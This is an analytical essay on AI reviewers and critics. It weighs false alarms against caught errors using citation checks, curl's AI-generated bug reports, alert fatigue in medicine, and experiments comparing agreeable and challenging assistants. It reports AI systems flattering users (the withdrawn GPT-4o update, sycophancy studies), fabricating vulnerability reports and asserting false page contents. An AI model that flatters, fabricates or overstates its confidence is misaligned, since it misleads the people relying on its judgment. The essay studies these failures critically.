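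The lawyer could also skip the model and open every cited page. The table is based on the assumption that this would reveal all five errors. The last column shows how each row compares with the one above it.

| What the lawyer does | Errors found | Sound citations checked for nothing | Extra false alarms per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 0 | 0 | |
| Uses the original prompt | 2.4 | 14.8 | 6.1 |
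| Uses the stricter prompt | 3.3 | 21.5 | 7.5 |
| Opens every cited page | 5 | 95 | 44 |

So the stricter prompt raises about 7.5 more false alarms for each additional error it finds. The drop in precision, from 14% to 13%, understates this because precision averages over all the flags. Only 12% of the additional flags are right.

The number of false alarms the stricter prompt adds per extra error caught depends heavily on the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, it is only about 1.3. The number also rises as errors get rarer. If one of the 100 citations had the wrong page, GPT-5.4's stricter prompt would add about 39 false alarms per extra error caught.

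### The break-even rule

Let $q$ be the chance that an objection is right, $B$ the benefit of a right objection and $C$ the cost of a wrong one. Raising the objection is worthwhile when

$$qB > (1-q)C, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{1}{1 + B/C}$$

A critic learns this rule in training when the penalty for a false objection is $C/B$. Only the ratio of benefit to cost matters.

Say it takes a lawyer ten minutes to open a cited page and compare it with the claim. In a court filing, a wrong page that nobody catches might do the firm as much harm as losing ten hours of work, through corrections and lost credibility. Catching it saves those ten hours minus the ten minutes of checking, so $B/C$ is 59 and the lawyer should check any citation with more than a 1.7% chance of being wrong. Even among the citations that GPT-5.4 passes with the stricter prompt, about 2.2% have the wrong page, so the lawyer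 should open all 100.

In a blog draft, the same mistake might take the writer half an hour to deal with after a reader complains. Catching it early saves 20 minutes, so $B/C$ is 2 and an objection is worth raising only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. GPT-5.4's flags fall far short of that with either prompt, so the writer would save time by ignoring them. Claude Opus 4.6's flags just meet the threshold with the stricter prompt, since about 35% of them are right.

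These minutes are invented, and Verma didn't measure how long checking takes in practice. But the two thresholds are so far apart that even rough guesses show one setting can't suit both writers. Lawyers may also benefit from catching errors in the other side's brief. Verma describes a California case, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a lawyer cited invented cases. The court refused to make the lawyer pay the opposing side, partly because that side hadn't pointed them out.

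### Time spent checking

In *Automated Code Review in Practice* (2024), Cihan, Haratian and colleagues studied an AI reviewer at a company where 238 people had access to it. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, but the average time to close a proposed change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Much of that time is waiting rather than work, and the trend differed between projects. The figure also covers good and bad comments together, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from false alarms and nitpicks.

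The harm from wrong objections is easier to see in bug reports to open-source projects, because the people who receive them keep public records. One such project is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, still works on it full time. Anyone can report a suspected vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

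Seven experienced maintainers assessed these reports, which were then arriving three or four times a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Each assessment took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several of the seven. In a newsletter dated December 20, 2025, Stenberg counted twelve submissions in one week that month through HackerOne, the platform curl used for reports. The team confirmed none of them, and Stenberg felt that the submissions had taken up nearly the whole week.

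The curl project began paying people for finding vulnerabilities in 2019 and paid over $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed ones. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the team used to confirm more than 15% of reports, but fewer than 5% from 2025 on. Some of the reports were entirely made up. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) shows one in which the faulty function didn't exist and the crash never happened. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

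A critic trained without a penalty for false objections learns to object to everything. A reporter who might get a reward and has nothing to lose has the same incentive. A small fee per report would have acted as a penalty. Stenberg considered charging one but decided against it because international payments and refunds would make more work, and the fee would also put off some people with real findings.

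The number of hours will differ in other kinds of review, since disproving a claim about how a large program behaves takes much longer than opening page 371 of a court opinion. But the imbalance remains, because someone has to give their attention to dismissing a wrong objection that took a single prompt to produce.

### When most of the objections are correct

In March 2026, curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and the reports improved. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that 15 to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The end of the rewards may not explain the improvement. When someone asked what the project had done, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed."

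Higher precision didn't reduce the work. In 2025, the team received about 3.5 reports a week and confirmed at most 5% of them, so a little over three a week weren't vulnerabilities. When it received seven a week and confirmed 15%, about six a week weren't vulnerabilities. The good reports also took longer, because the team couldn't dismiss them at a glance and had to write a fix and a public notice for every real vulnerability. In his June 5, 2026 newsletter, Stenberg apologized for leaving other contributors' changes waiting because security reports had taken up his time.

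HackerOne had a similar problem with the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that paid for vulnerabilities found in open-source software, with 80% of each reward going to the finder and 20% to the project. HackerOne paused new submissions on March 27, saying that AI had expanded discovery and shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them (HackerOne, 2026). The statement doesn't mention false reports. The fund paid only for vulnerabilities that a project had already confirmed and fixed, so a false report earned nothing, but projects still had to assess every claim.

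The pause also led Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, to pause its own bug bounty program. The project's *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that it had relied on the fund since 2016 and could no longer pay for reports itself.

False reports haven't disappeared everywhere. Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source reward program after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google still paid rewards and curl didn't, which may partly explain the difference.

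Nitpicks account for much of the remaining load at curl. In November 2026, the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service it had signed up for. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three weren't bugs at all and one was completely wrong.

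The scanner reported 45 findings as vulnerabilities, and 41 of them identified a real problem, a precision of 91%. If only vulnerabilities count, its precision was 11%, partly because the team had recently become stricter about what counts as one. Stenberg calls the problems more theoretical than the ones users report, and thinks some are unlikely to cause trouble in practice. Nearly two weeks after the email arrived, the team still had 11 of the problems to fix. Stenberg writes that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

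Fixing small flaws can prevent bigger problems later, though. A developer of HAProxy, another open-source program, commented under *High-Quality Chaos* that the project expects to save time by fixing minor bugs early, before a new feature turns one of them into a vulnerability. Fixing a nitpick in a draft rarely has this benefit, because a clumsy sentence on page 3 won't become a fatal flaw when the author adds a paragraph on page 10.

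### Sound work changed for the worse

An author who accepts a false alarm can damage work that was fine. For example, OSS Scanner's one completely wrong finding had the issue backwards, and the proposed fix would have replaced curl's correct method with one that created the vulnerability described in the finding. The maintainers noticed because they knew the code and checked the claim.

A correct objection can also come with a bad fix. In one project, models from one company approved 19 proposed fixes. Agarwal then had a model from another company examine them, and it found mistakes in three.

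In the brief with 100 citations, 5 of which are faulty, GPT-5.4 with the original prompt finds 2.4 errors and raises 14.8 false alarms. If the lawyer fixes every error it finds but also replaces more than about one in six of the wrongly flagged citations with faulty ones, the brief ends up with more faulty citations than it started with. A lawyer who opens the cited pages will rarely do that. But a program that replaced every wrongly flagged citation with another page from the same case would leave the brief with about 17 faulty citations, even if it repaired every real error it found.

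Experiments with models show the same effect when no person checks the objection before the change is made. For example, Xi and colleagues' more aggressive math critic led to too many right answers being changed to wrong ones. It is much less clear how often human authors spoil a sound paper to satisfy an AI reviewer. Authors can refuse, but adding an unnecessary caveat is often quicker than arguing with a referee.

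### Real warnings ignored

Hospitals have long had this problem. When doctors order drugs by computer, the software warns them about allergies, high doses and dangerous combinations. A review of the research, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. That shows how little notice doctors take of them, but many of the overrides were probably right, since a patient may have taken two drugs together safely for years. The override rate therefore doesn't measure how many dangers doctors miss.

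*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), a study of 112 primary care clinicians, provides more direct evidence that volume matters. Acceptance of reminders fell by about 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and it fell further when more of the reminders were repeats. But the clinicians did not gradually stop responding to a newly introduced alert, which suggests that they ration their attention or learn which alerts are uninformative, rather than simply wearing out.

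The 30% figure shouldn't be applied to drafts, because an author has days to consider a review while a doctor may have seconds, but a smaller loss could still matter. If the extra false alarms from GPT-5.4's stricter prompt make the lawyer skip more than 27% of its flags, it will catch fewer errors than the original prompt would with a lawyer who checked every flag. This assumes the lawyer skips flags at random, and one who could tell which to skip would lose less.

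The maintainers of curl refused to ignore individual reports. Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that the reports are now usually accurate, so ignoring them would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities. But the project accepted no reports at all in July so that the maintainers could rest, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. At one report a day, with 15% confirmed, four or five real vulnerabilities would have had to wait until August. The maintainers still believed the reports but had run out of time to handle them, and a reviewer can cause the same problem with correct objections.

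### Advice and obligation

Heng Li's main complaint about AI reviews is that authors have to answer them. Most journals require a response to every point in a review, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Li once saw an AI raise more than 30 points on a paper that Li was also reviewing, and imagines the authors' despair at having to answer them all. Li is less worried about AI reviews used as a second opinion that authors are free to ignore.

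False alarms take up far more of an author's time when every objection must be answered. As a rough example, suppose a reviewer raises 30 objections, of which ten are worth answering, and each takes two minutes to read and half an hour to answer properly. An author who can choose which to answer spends one hour reading and five hours answering. An author who must answer them all spends 16 hours, including ten hours on objections the author has already recognized as useless.

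The obligation also changes how cautious the reviewer should be. If a right objection saves the author two hours and a wrong one wastes two minutes, the reviewer should raise anything with more than a 1.6% chance of being right. If a wrong one wastes 32 minutes, the threshold is 21%. A reviewer that gives useful optional advice could therefore be a poor referee, even if its objections are right just as often.

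Being free to ignore objections helps authors only if they can recognize a bad one by reading it. The particle physicist who rated GPT-5.2's request for unpublished numbers could do so immediately, as could most authors faced with demands that ignore their field's habits. But the lawyer has to open the page to find out whether a flag on a citation is wrong. Ignoring the flag saves that time but risks missing an error.

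Journals also have good reason to require answers, because the author is the person most likely to dismiss a valid objection, especially one that would mean repeating an experiment. Li acknowledges this bias but argues that a long review that misses the main scientific issues is far worse.

The results from the AAAI-26 conference are consistent with Li's view. Authors there liked the AI reviews in many respects, despite complaints about nitpicking, and they didn't have to answer the reviews point by point. But the conference had no comparison group of authors who were required to answer, so its results can't show that the requirement would have changed authors' opinions. Li found no study of how AI reviews affect an ordinary journal's review process.

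Curl's disclosure policy requires the security team to acknowledge each report, investigate it and explain any rejection. The project also couldn't easily drop minor vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that software projects publish vulnerabilities under a shared numbering scheme, CVE, which has an appeals process, so if curl declines to give a real vulnerability a number, someone else will.

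### Limits, labels and the right not to answer

A cap on objections reduces the work, but it raises precision only if the reviewer can put its better objections first. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 flags about 17 citations in the brief. Five of these chosen at random would contain, on average, 0.7 errors and 4.3 false alarms, the same proportion as before. A cap can also exclude good objections, as the limit of five did for GPT-5.4 in Kim and colleagues' test.

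Curl now allows each contributor two open proposals for code changes at a time, with or without AI, so that people finish one properly before offering more. Stenberg's newsletter of October 24, 2026 describes a sharp rise in proposed changes made with AI, some from people who didn't seem to understand what their agent had written. A limit per person wouldn't do much about the vulnerability reports, which were then arriving at about ten a day from many people, some of whom had run the same tools and found the same things.

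Severity labels would let an author start with the most serious problems, but people who want attention inflate them. When curl still paid rewards, reporters labeled every report critical in the hope of getting the largest ones, according to LWN's account of a talk by Stenberg. AI reviewers can exaggerate too. Agarwal's adversarial agents lowered the severity score in 8 of the 9 cases where he measured the change. OSS Scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings low and one medium, but the curl team reduced the medium one to low and decided that 40 of the 45 weren't vulnerabilities, so most of the low ratings were also too high.

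A severity label is more useful when the recipient of the report assigns it. Since October 26, 2026, curl has handled vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them, and kept only serious ones private. The team can quickly tell that over 90% of submissions aren't serious. Reporters almost never understate a problem, so few serious ones should be made public by mistake. Stenberg expects more people to share the work, though not less work per report. However, attackers get slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws.

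The same approach could work for a journal. An editor could sort an AI reviewer's objections into those that could change the decision and those the author may ignore, and require answers only to the first kind. This would take some of the editor's time, but it would spare the author many pointless replies without letting the author decide alone which objections matter.

Confidence statements are the remedy that best fits the break-even rule. If a reviewer gave the probability that each objection was right, the lawyer could check every objection above 1.7% and the blogger every objection above 33%, using the same review. But the probabilities must be calibrated, so that about 80% of the objections marked "80%" turn out to be right. In Verma's test, GPT-5 made false claims about what a page "explicitly says", so confident wording can't replace calibrated probabilities.

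Reviewers may also misstate their confidence if that gets them more attention. According to LWN, curl asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, which worked three or four times before people stopped admitting it. Training a model on whether authors act on its objections would similarly reward it for sounding sure.

Evidence that the author can check is harder to fake than a number. Stenberg finds that AI-assisted reports now often come with a good demonstration, a short program that triggers the problem. For a citation, the equivalent would be the cited page with the relevant sentence marked. With evidence like this, the author can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, but it is little help in judging whether a real problem is important. Most of OSS Scanner's findings were real bugs, and many came with a demonstration, but the team still had to decide whether they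 mattered.

Shorter objections would also take less work to handle. Stenberg complains that AI reports are repetitive and hundreds of lines long even when the problem is simple. Under curl's current policy, people should explain problems briefly in their own words. Stenberg thinks a good report starts with a short paragraph written by a person, followed by the details.

The right to dismiss a point without reply saves the most time and carries the most risk. Li would go further and let editors discard a whole review if they strongly suspect an AI wrote it. That would spare authors 30 pointless answers, but editors would also miss any serious error the review had found. Editors would also have to recognize AI text, and Li admits that detection reports aren't conclusive and that a reviewer can always claim to have used AI only for polishing. A rule based on the objections themselves would avoid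 both problems. For example, an editor could excuse authors from answering any objection, from a person or a model, that doesn't identify a passage in the paper and explain what is wrong with it. The rule would need an exception for omissions, such as a missing comparison group, because there is no passage to identify.

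## Whether people accept an assistant that disagrees

An author who can ignore a reviewer's objections can usually also switch to a reviewer that praises the draft. The evidence on whether people do this is mixed. Most respondents to a survey about the AI reviews at AAAI-26 found them useful. In experiments on personal conflicts and politics, however, people preferred assistants that agreed with them.

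Accepting a critical assistant can mean liking it, trusting it, changing one's mind because of it, or using it again, and people may do one of these without the others.

### What authors thought of their AI reviews

AAAI-26 provided AI reviews alongside human ones. A multi-step system wrote and checked the AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members to fill in a questionnaire about each review, and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review on a scale from −2 to 2.

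The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table gives their five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| What respondents judged | Advantage of AI reviews over human ones |
|---|---|
| Accurately identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
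| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not dwelling on minor issues | −0.38 |

Of those who answered about AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. A slightly larger share, 61.5%, expected them to be useful in future peer review. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, although the AI had criticized the authors' work.

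The written comments suggest that people objected to poor criticism more than to criticism itself. The most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance badly. The next four were nitpicking, excessive length, factual errors and a shallow grasp of the field. Harshness was not among the top five. (GPT-5.4 sorted the comments into themes, and only 320 were usable.)

The people who chose to respond may not be typical. Authors sent in 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers that received one. Of those who answered about AI reviews, 57.8% said they had expected the reviews to be useful, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

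The sizes of the advantages are also less certain than they look, because different mixes of people rated the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. In an invented example, authors give human reviews an average of 0 and AI reviews 0.3, while committee members give them 0.8 and 0.9. The AI advantage is 0.3 among authors and 0.1 among committee members, but 0.45 overall with this mix of respondents. Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group, so the mix probably doesn't explain the preference for AI reviews, though it could have exaggerated it.

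The AI reviews were also easy to accept because they gave no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. Researchers whose papers were rejected, like those whose papers were accepted, rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones. That could mean they valued the criticism despite the rejection, but they could also blame human reviewers for that decision. The survey results might have been different if the AI reviews had decided which papers were accepted.

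### Assistants that take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on people seeking advice about personal conflicts. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from an online forum whose users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported the writer or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds.

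In the live conversations, people rated the supportive model's answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. They trusted its competence and integrity more, by about 0.4 points each, and were more willing to use it again for similar questions, by 0.61 points, or 13%.

These differences are modest, considering that the other model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable," according to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. It therefore sided against the user whatever they had done. Judging from the published differences, it still averaged about 5 out of 7 for answer quality and 4.7 for willingness to use it again, both above the middle of the scale.

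The experiments can't show how people would respond to an assistant that agreed when they were right and disagreed when they were wrong. They also had no neutral version, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so the gap could come from pleasure at being supported, annoyance at being condemned, or both.

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) reports a similar preference among 1,000 people who talked to assistants with different opinions and personalities. Participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions and rated them warmer, more trustworthy and more competent. A matching personality had little or no such effect. The competence ratings are the most worrying for an AI reviewer, because an author might take an objection as a sign that it doesn't understand the subject.

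*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants thought chatbots that challenged their political beliefs were highly biased and chatbots that supported those beliefs were unbiased. The third experiment separated the effect of giving facts on the user's side from the effect of telling the user they are right, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on people's opinions, and the validation for most of the effect on their enjoyment. If the same holds for reviews, an AI reviewer could present unwelcome facts without losing all of its appeal, as long as it also credited what the author got right.

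### Different amounts of disagreement

A good reviewer should neither support nor oppose someone automatically. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested something closer to this behavior. They made four versions of an assistant from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The first had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, point out problems in the user's reasoning and stay respectful. The second had no special instructions. The third looked for reasons to support the user and disagreed gently, and the fourth put agreement before accuracy.

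The researchers first measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as making a four-day workweek standard, with one of the versions and rated that version on five-point scales.

| Version | Right answers under pressure | Respect, compared with the accuracy-first version | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version |
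|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the accuracy-first version about half a point less than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. Neither agreeable version did significantly better than the ordinary one on any of the three ratings, even though the strongly agreeable one gave up nearly all its right answers under pressure. A company that wants satisfied users therefore has a reason to keep its assistant's usual agreeableness, but this study gives it no reason to add more.

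The policy questions have no agreed right answers, so participants experienced the accuracy-first version's disagreement without seeing it save them from a mistake. An author who is told that a table contradicts the abstract, however, can look at both and see that the reviewer was right. Naveed and Fain also ran a writing task, in which people got feedback on their draft emails, but they report ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust only for the policy discussions.

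Participants didn't cut their conversations short when the assistant disagreed. They averaged 3.57 exchanges per topic with the accuracy-first version and 3.38 with the ordinary one, a difference that was not significant. But these were paid volunteers completing a task, so this is weak evidence that they would have opened the assistant again the next day.

A longer study suggests that the preference for agreement doesn't fade quickly. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had people discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI. The study had 1,364 participants, including a control group that used no AI. The agreeable AI consistently made people feel more understood than the other two did. People also found it more helpful, felt better after talking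 to it and were more inclined to follow its advice.

"More helpful" may not have meant more informative. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants rated the agreeable AI higher than the neutral one for emotional support, but not for practical advice or new perspectives.

They also let 500 people try all three kinds of AI, unlabeled and in random order, and choose one to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the agreeable one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. The reported test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%, so at least about a fifth of participants chose the challenging AI. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

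### Disliked but persuasive

People can dislike a critical assistant and still act on what it tells them. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants discussed real conflicts of their own with a model. Those the model disagreed with felt less in the right than the others, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were more willing to apologize or make amends. In an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those the model had disagreed with apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others.

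Without a neutral version for comparison, this difference could mean that the supportive model made people more stubborn. But Rathje and colleagues found that, compared with a control group that talked about cats and dogs, people whose political views were challenged by chatbots came to hold those views less extremely and with less certainty. Participants called these same chatbots highly biased.

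Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the "human" reply more and rated it higher, but the label didn't significantly change how the reply affected their judgment. Low trust ratings for a critical AI reviewer therefore don't prove that authors will disregard it.

Satisfaction with a reviewer is a poor measure of its influence. At AAAI-26, most respondents found the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8% of committee members who answered questions about an AI review said it had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. One reason may be that they also had human reviews and their own reading to go on. The AI may also have raised correct points that didn't affect whether the paper deserved to be published.

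### The complaints about GPT-4o and GPT-5

The over-agreeable GPT-4o update to ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, provides evidence from ordinary use, though it is harder to interpret. Users who tried the update before release liked it. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable" because of a focus on short-term satisfaction. People who enjoy a flattering answer may therefore still object to a model that flatters them all the time, and a test of single answers can miss this.

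In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Many users complained, some because the new model felt cold and some because they had grown attached to the old one. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. It then made GPT-5 warmer, saying users had found the model too formal.

The second change altered the model's manner, its abilities and the choice of models all at once, and OpenAI's remedy was mainly a friendlier manner. The complaints therefore don't show that users rejected first a model that agreed too much and then one that agreed too little. Neither episode tested how users react when an assistant finds a real mistake in their work, and in both, the public heard mostly from people who felt strongly enough to complain. To learn more about tolerance for criticism, OpenAI could compare how often people return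 after ChatGPT corrects them and after it agrees with them, and check whether the corrections were right.

### The work and the person

The most obvious difference between AAAI-26 and the experiments is what the AI criticized. The conference reviews were about papers. Cheng and colleagues' model told people they had behaved badly, and Rathje and colleagues' chatbots challenged beliefs that many people consider part of who they are, such as their views on gun control and abortion. People probably tolerate criticism of a proof better than criticism of their character.

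This is only an inference, because the studies differ in many other ways. Researchers expect criticism when they submit a paper, and many of them use AI at work. The conference also compared AI reviews with human reviews, not with reviews from an AI that praised every paper. Authors were therefore comparing two critical reviews and had less reason to prefer one for agreeing with them. A fairer test would have the same people bring an essay and a personal conflict to the same assistant, and vary whether it agreed with them about each.

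In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 228 people rated the kinds of support they wanted when seeking advice about a personal situation. They wanted much less emotional support and reassurance from an AI than from someone close to them, but about as much practical information. This suggests that an author may not miss reassurance when an AI reviewer criticizes their work. One reason to doubt this is that most people in the same researchers' choice experiment picked the AI that made them feel understood.

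### Tone

A warmer tone seems to help, but it doesn't remove the preference for agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their agreeable, neutral and challenging AIs identical instructions about tone, and people still preferred the agreeable one. Naveed and Fain told their accuracy-first version to be respectful, but people rated it almost a point lower for respect than the strongly agreeable version. Some people apparently experience polite disagreement as disrespect. Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as how much it agreed, so they can't say which lowered the ratings.

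Sun and Wang varied tone and agreement separately. Each of 224 people discussed self-driving cars with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Some versions came around to the user's opinion, and others kept presenting both sides. Some paid compliments, and others were neutral in tone. The participants then rated how authentic the assistant seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Comes around to the user's opinion | Keeps presenting both sides |
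|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The complimentary assistant seemed more genuine when it kept its own opinion than when it adopted the user's. People may have suspected that an assistant that both praised them and adopted their opinion was trying to please them. The neutral assistant seemed more genuine when it adopted the user's opinion, and people seem to have taken this as sincere agreement. Seeming genuine was linked to trust. For an AI reviewer, this suggests that an occasional compliment won't make its objections seem insincere, while a neutral tone could make unjustified agreement more convincing.

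However, the differences are small, and participants rated the complimentary versions as only 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral ones. The assistant that held its position also never argued against the user, so it was milder than a reviewer that objects. Even so, participants whose assistant kept presenting both sides reported more annoyance and more searching for flaws in its answers than those whose assistant came to agree with them, and compliments did not significantly change this. The annoyance is a drawback, but an author who looks for flaws in an objection may also be more likely to spot a false alarm.

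Cheng and colleagues also tested a warmer style by rewriting replies to sound like a close friend. This didn't significantly change people's judgment of who was in the right. The preprint's estimates suggest the warmer style raised trust in the disagreeing reply's integrity by about 0.4 points and slightly lowered it for the supportive reply. In the published version, only the difference between these two effects remained significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. This weak evidence fits Sun and Wang's result that friendliness works better with disagreement than with agreement.

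### Asking for criticism

People who ask for criticism will probably find it easier to accept, and Cai and colleagues make consent a condition of using antagonistic AI responsibly. The experiments offer little direct evidence of whether asking helps, because researchers assigned most participants to an agreeable or disagreeable assistant without asking which they wanted. Participants came closest to requesting criticism when Ibrahim and colleagues let them choose an AI after a short trial. Their preferences differed, but the results don't show whether those who chose the challenging AI stayed happy with it.

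Asking for criticism can also make an objection less convincing, since the author may discount it as if it came from an appointed devil's advocate. An author could instead ask for an honest assessment and leave the reviewer free to approve the work. Objections might then be less expected but more informative. A useful experiment would give authors the same correct objections after they asked for either criticism or only help with the wording, and count how many objections they acted on in each case.

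### Past mistakes and other readers

An author who has wasted time on a mistaken objection has good reason to be skeptical of the next one. The preference experiments don't test this effect, since most of them concern opinions or personal disputes in which neither side is clearly right. At AAAI-26, most respondents found the AI reviews useful despite their errors, but each paper got only one AI review, so authors had little chance to lose patience over several rounds.

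The closest evidence concerns repeated disagreement rather than repeated mistakes. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examines whether people accept an AI's advice more readily after a period in which it held back. In the comparison group, whose AI did not hold back, the researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement early on became less receptive later. If anything, more disagreement went with higher acceptance, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out an effect in either direction. The result does not support the idea that experts stop listening to an AI just because it often disagrees with them.

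People's willingness to accept an objection may also depend on who else can read it. In the experiments, the assistant's remarks were private. At AAAI-26, committee members could read the AI's criticism of a paper while deciding what to do with it, and some respondents worried that it would mislead them. An author can delete a mistaken objection from a private draft, but may have to disprove it if an editor sees it. The author may also resent a correct objection that would have been welcome before submission. None of these studies compared authors who saw objections in private with authors who saw the same objections in front of an editor, so the size of this effect is unknown.

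## Whether friction improves the finished work

People may enjoy using a reviewer whose objections are wrong, and an author can ignore a correct objection or answer it with a vague caveat instead of fixing the problem. To find out whether friction improves the work, researchers have to compare finished versions. Ideally, they would randomly assign authors a challenging or an agreeable reviewer, then have experts judge the final drafts without knowing which reviewer each author had. No study covered here has done this with scientific papers or legal briefs, but one has come close with emails.

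### Writers who got tougher feedback

Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails without help, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbor. Each person then got feedback on the drafts from one of the four assistants that Naveed and Fain also used for policy discussions. The assistant could comment but not rewrite, so people revised the emails themselves. GPT-5.6-Sol graded every draft from 0 to 5 without knowing which assistant had commented on it.

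| Assistant | Average gain in grade | Average number of words added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 0.34 | 14.7 |
| No special instructions | 0.29 | 8.9 |
| Mildly agreeable | 0.32 | 6.7 |
| Strongly agreeable | 0.24 | 8.8 |

People who used the accuracy-first assistant added significantly more text than those who used the mildly agreeable one, but their emails were not significantly better than anyone else's. Compared with the ordinary assistant, the accuracy-first one could plausibly have raised the final grade by up to 0.18 points or lowered it by up to 0.13, so any effect was small.

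One reason may be that a tough reviewer has little to find in a complaint about headphones. There are no statistics to check or missing comparison group to point out, and most adults can write one. All four assistants also had instructions to comment on clarity, grammar, tone and whether the email covered the required points, so even the agreeable ones probably gave some useful advice. The study had no group that revised without feedback, so part of the gain may have come from rereading the draft.

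In the policy discussions, people changed their opinion ratings about equally often with every assistant, in 36 to 39% of discussions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. This could mean that people were reconsidering their views, but the questions had no right answers, so the drop in confidence can't show that anyone's thinking improved.

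Feedback made more difference in a university course, where essays depended on knowing the material. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The teaching assistants wrote some of the feedback alone. For the rest, an AI system suggested comments that they could adopt, edit or reject. Students who got the AI-assisted feedback wrote better revisions. The researchers think this was partly because the AI covered every item in the grading guide. Both groups got criticism from a person, so the trial is evidence for more complete feedback rather than tougher feedback.

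### Challenging the reviewers at a conference

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger randomized trial, in which an AI system challenged reviewers instead of authors. The system commented on human reviews at the ICLR 2025 conference, looking for vague criticism, questions that the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

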